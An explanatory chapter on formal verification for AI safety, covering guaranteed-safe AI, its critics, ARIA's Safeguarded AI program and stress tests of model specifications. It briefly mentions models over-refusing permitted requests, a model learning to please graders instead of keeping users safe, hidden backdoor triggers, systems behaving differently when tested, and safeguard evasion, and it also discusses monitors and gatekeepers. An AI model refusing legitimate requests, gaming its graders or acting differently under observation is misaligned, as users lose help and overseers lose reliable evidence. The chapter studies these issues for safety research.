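A network that labels every image "stop sign" is robust, just as a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order. If a network mislabels an image, robustness around that image means that it gives every nearby image the same wrong label. Requiring robustness at every possible image would not help. A series of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, so a network whose label stayed the same after every tiny change would have to label all images the same way. Researchers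 therefore require robustness only around chosen images, and the proof does not cover images outside those neighborhoods.

Closeness in pixels also differs from closeness in meaning. Two photos of a stop sign taken from slightly different angles can differ greatly in their pixels, though any driver would recognize the sign in both. In text, adding the word "not" is a small change that should often reverse the answer.

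### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something much more ambitious, which is to prove limits on what an AI system does to the world. They want each system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three components:

| Component | What it does | Closest term in the scheme of three gaps |
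|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | Environment model, M |
| Safety specification | Describes mathematically which effects are acceptable | Requirements, R |
| Verifier | Produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model | Evaluator, E |

Suppose a neural network controls the power of a machine. The safety specification is that T, the number of degrees by which the machine is warmer than the room, never exceeds 50. The world model is a simple law of cooling in which the machine keeps 90% of T each minute and gains h degrees from the power that the network chooses.

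```
next T = 0.9 × T + h
```

The verifier uses a tool like those in the competition to prove that the network keeps h at 5 or below whenever T is between 0 and 50. The next T is then at most 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. A machine that starts within the limit stays within it forever, by the same reasoning as a loop invariant.

Suppose dust blocks the fan and the machine keeps 95% of its extra heat each minute. If h stayed at 5, T would climb toward 100. The theorem would still be true, but its cooling law would no longer describe the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues try to prevent this kind of model gap by requiring the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. A cautious engineer could assume from the start that the machine might keep up to 95% of its extra heat. The proof would then work only if h never exceeds 2.5, so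 the guarantee still holds when dust blocks the fan, but the machine can heat itself only half as fast.

The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit which becomes reliable as the verifier does more computation. The world model can also be a set of possible models, to allow for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, but someone still has to decide which models belong in the set. If a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something fatal, the overall limit is about 1%. Proving a limit of one in a billion instead would hardly lower it.

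The main argument for formally verifying a model's behavior is that tests can't guarantee it. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Even without an adversary, testing gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. They also point out that the inference fails if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

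Their historical comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports using models in design, but bridge engineers also rely on inspections, safety margins and decades of experience with the same materials. Unlike a bridge, a capable AI system might also look for flaws in the engineer's model.

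Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that humans could build artificial general intelligence that provably satisfies human requirements, that AI would soon make this feasible, and that no other path guarantees control. The last claim is nearly true by definition, because by a guarantee they mean a proof. It doesn't show that such a proof is available, or that weaker evidence would be inadequate.

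### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Their proof ruled out certain internal software failures, but it didn't rule out a broken transistor or guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

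Most of the AI risks that worry people involve human bodies or minds, which are far harder to model than a spacecraft. One proposed application was a DNA-making machine that comes with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of activity in a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of it to start from, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain, using 1.4 petabytes of data. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and adds that biologists don't yet know what all human DNA does.

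Misinformation may be even harder. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a political speech or a private email, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context. To settle such cases, a world model would have to include the reader's beliefs.

A commenter replied that Dickson's essay attacks a stronger proposal than the one made by the people it criticizes. They had suggested DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in one place or stop after a set time. None of these requires a simulated human body.

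The two sides are discussing different theorems. "This machine never makes a sequence on the list" is a property of the machine's software, and a proof of it could use much the same methods as a proof about a file parser. Proving "This machine never makes anything harmful" also requires reasoning about biology. A machine that satisfies the first theorem could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, and it may also make harmless-looking fragments that a customer could join later. The first theorem is probably still worth proving, since it would stop anyone from ordering a known pathogen outright, but it doesn't establish the broader safety claim.

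Dickson also argued that such proofs would be worth a fortune, so their absence for drones and cars is evidence that they aren't feasible. Defenders answer that the past is a poor guide when attackers and tools are both changing so fast. They turned out to be right about proving. The first challenge listed at the end of *Provably safe systems* was to fully automate formal verification, and AI models now write proofs of millions of lines. But Dickson had expected AI to help much less with modeling and specification than with proving, so this progress doesn't answer the objection, and nobody has reported similar progress in modeling the human body.

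A further objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine a customer is using is the one in the proof. Anyone can recheck the mathematics, but the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need continual physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

### What became of the program

The largest test of the idea has been Safeguarded AI, a program run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared. The program began that year and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a layer of verified checks between the AI and the world.

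The program has since changed direction, as its director explains in the May 2026 version of its plan (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). Because AI progressed faster than expected, the agency moved £18 million from training its own models to building tools for AI-assisted verification. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper also came to look less likely, and the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. The canceled part, listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, would have given a non-profit organization the £18 million to develop machine-learning capabilities.

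The program's applications now start with cybersecurity. This fits Dickson's argument fairly well, because computers are the part of the world that people can describe most exactly. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems, including energy grids, medical devices and transport. One design in the plan resembles the heating example. It has a main controller, a monitor that watches it, and a simpler backup, and the proof covers all three together. If the main controller is a neural network, the proof only has to show that the backup takes over in time, which may be much easier than proving that the network always chooses well.

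For systems too complicated to analyze directly, Ammann proposes training a second network to find the certificate, which corresponds to "T is at most 50" in the heating example. As with a machine-written proof, nobody has to trust this second network, because the certificate is much easier to check than to find.

Ammann also accepts two of the difficulties that critics raised. As proofs grow, trust in them depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. Anyone relying on a proof also needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the actual system. The plan treats both as research problems, along with the question of who gets to decide how much risk is acceptable.

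*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also emphasizes infrastructure and ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that people can't fully monitor what AI agents do, and that verifying even the parts of a system that people can define formally leaves an agent fewer weaknesses to exploit. A model confined by verified software can still give bad advice, but it should have more trouble stealing a password. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favors using AI to write verified software, but insists that this doesn't replace other work on AI safety.

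### Behavior documents as specifications

Developers publish prose specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These serve some of the purposes of a software specification, because developers can train a model to follow them and outsiders can point to responses that depart from them. But no proof assistant can check a model against either document, and much of their wording, such as a request to be honest or to avoid harm, needs interpretation.

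Suppose a document tells a model to respect adults' choices and protect users' well-being, and a user asks for a plan for a seven-day water fast. Refusing seems to break the first principle, and supplying the plan seems to break the second. "Well-being" might mean only immediate safety, or it might include long-term health. If two answers both supply the plan with a warning, but only one asks about medical conditions, the document may give no reason to prefer either.

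*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found all three problems. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values, and collected responses from twelve leading models. Some principles contradicted each other, some wording allowed several interpretations, and some guidance was too coarse to separate a better response from a worse one. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common as in other scenarios.

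The method resembles TiCoder, which asks the user about whichever test divides the candidate programs most evenly. The scenarios that divide the models show where to look for unclear clauses, so nobody has to guess in advance. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports disagreement even among models trained on the same specification, so different companies' values can't fully explain it.

Disagreement between models is still an imperfect guide to violations. If violations occurred in 1% of ordinary scenarios, they would occur in only 5% to 13% of the divisive ones. A developer may also have deliberately left some choices open, so different answers can all be acceptable. Agreement is weak evidence of compliance too, since models trained on similar text can share a misreading. Because the researchers built the scenarios to force hard choices, the results don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary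 conversations.

Unclear clauses also matter during training. *Mind the Gap* cites work by Buyl and colleagues on the discretion such clauses give annotators, the people who rank a model's answers for training. When principles conflict, the annotators and the training algorithm have to resolve the conflict. If most annotators prefer refusing the fasting plan, the model learns to refuse, and this becomes part of its effective specification even though nobody wrote it down.

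To measure how well a model complies with its written specification, researchers typically write scenarios, collect the model's responses, and have people or another model judge each response against the specification. The result depends on the scenarios and on the judge. When the specification is ambiguous, two careful judges can reach opposite verdicts, so a compliance rate of 95% may reflect the judge's interpretation as much as the model's behavior.

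Compliance tests also tend to miss rare failures, as small trial releases of software do. A failure that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations would still happen about ten times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

### Rules or purposes

An AI company can respond to an unclear clause by writing a more explicit rule, or by explaining the clause's purpose and training the model to apply it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution each do some of both. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so OpenAI's rules take precedence over a developer's instructions, and a developer's over a user's. The constitution relies more on explaining reasons, but it also includes a short list of things the model must never do.

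Explicit rules are easier to check and harder to argue with. "Never provide a fasting plan longer than three days" is narrow enough that judges will usually agree on whether a response breaks it and users can predict what the model will do. But a user can ask for a three-day plan and then for the next three days, much as an agent can pay two $600 refunds under a $1,000 limit. The rule may also stop the model from helping a doctor prepare a supervised fast. In the stress tests, the models systematically refused some requests they should have accepted, and more rules could easily lead to more of these refusals.

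A model that understands why long fasts are dangerous could handle both cases without a new rule for either. This is the strongest reason to teach purposes, because nobody can list every situation in advance. But it is hard to find out which purpose the model has learned. Suppose human graders reward answers that keep users safe. "Keep the user safe" and "write what graders consider safe" would earn the same reward whenever the graders judge correctly. They lead to different behavior only where graders make mistakes, and there the training scores can't reveal the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees partly because a trained system may adopt a different goal even when the specification contains the right one.

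Rules don't avoid that problem entirely, because a model has to learn to follow them too. It may have learned to obey a rule only in the kinds of conversation that training included. A rule that separate software enforces, such as a gateway's refund limit, doesn't depend on what the model learned, but a gateway can't determine which answers keep a user safe.

For a few actions with irreversible consequences, a firm rule seems better than relying on the model's judgment, since an unnecessary refusal usually does much less harm than a disaster. In ordinary conversation, most mistakes are small and a list of rules would have to be endless, so a developer has little choice but to rely on the model's judgment and keep testing it, including on requests that no written specification covers.
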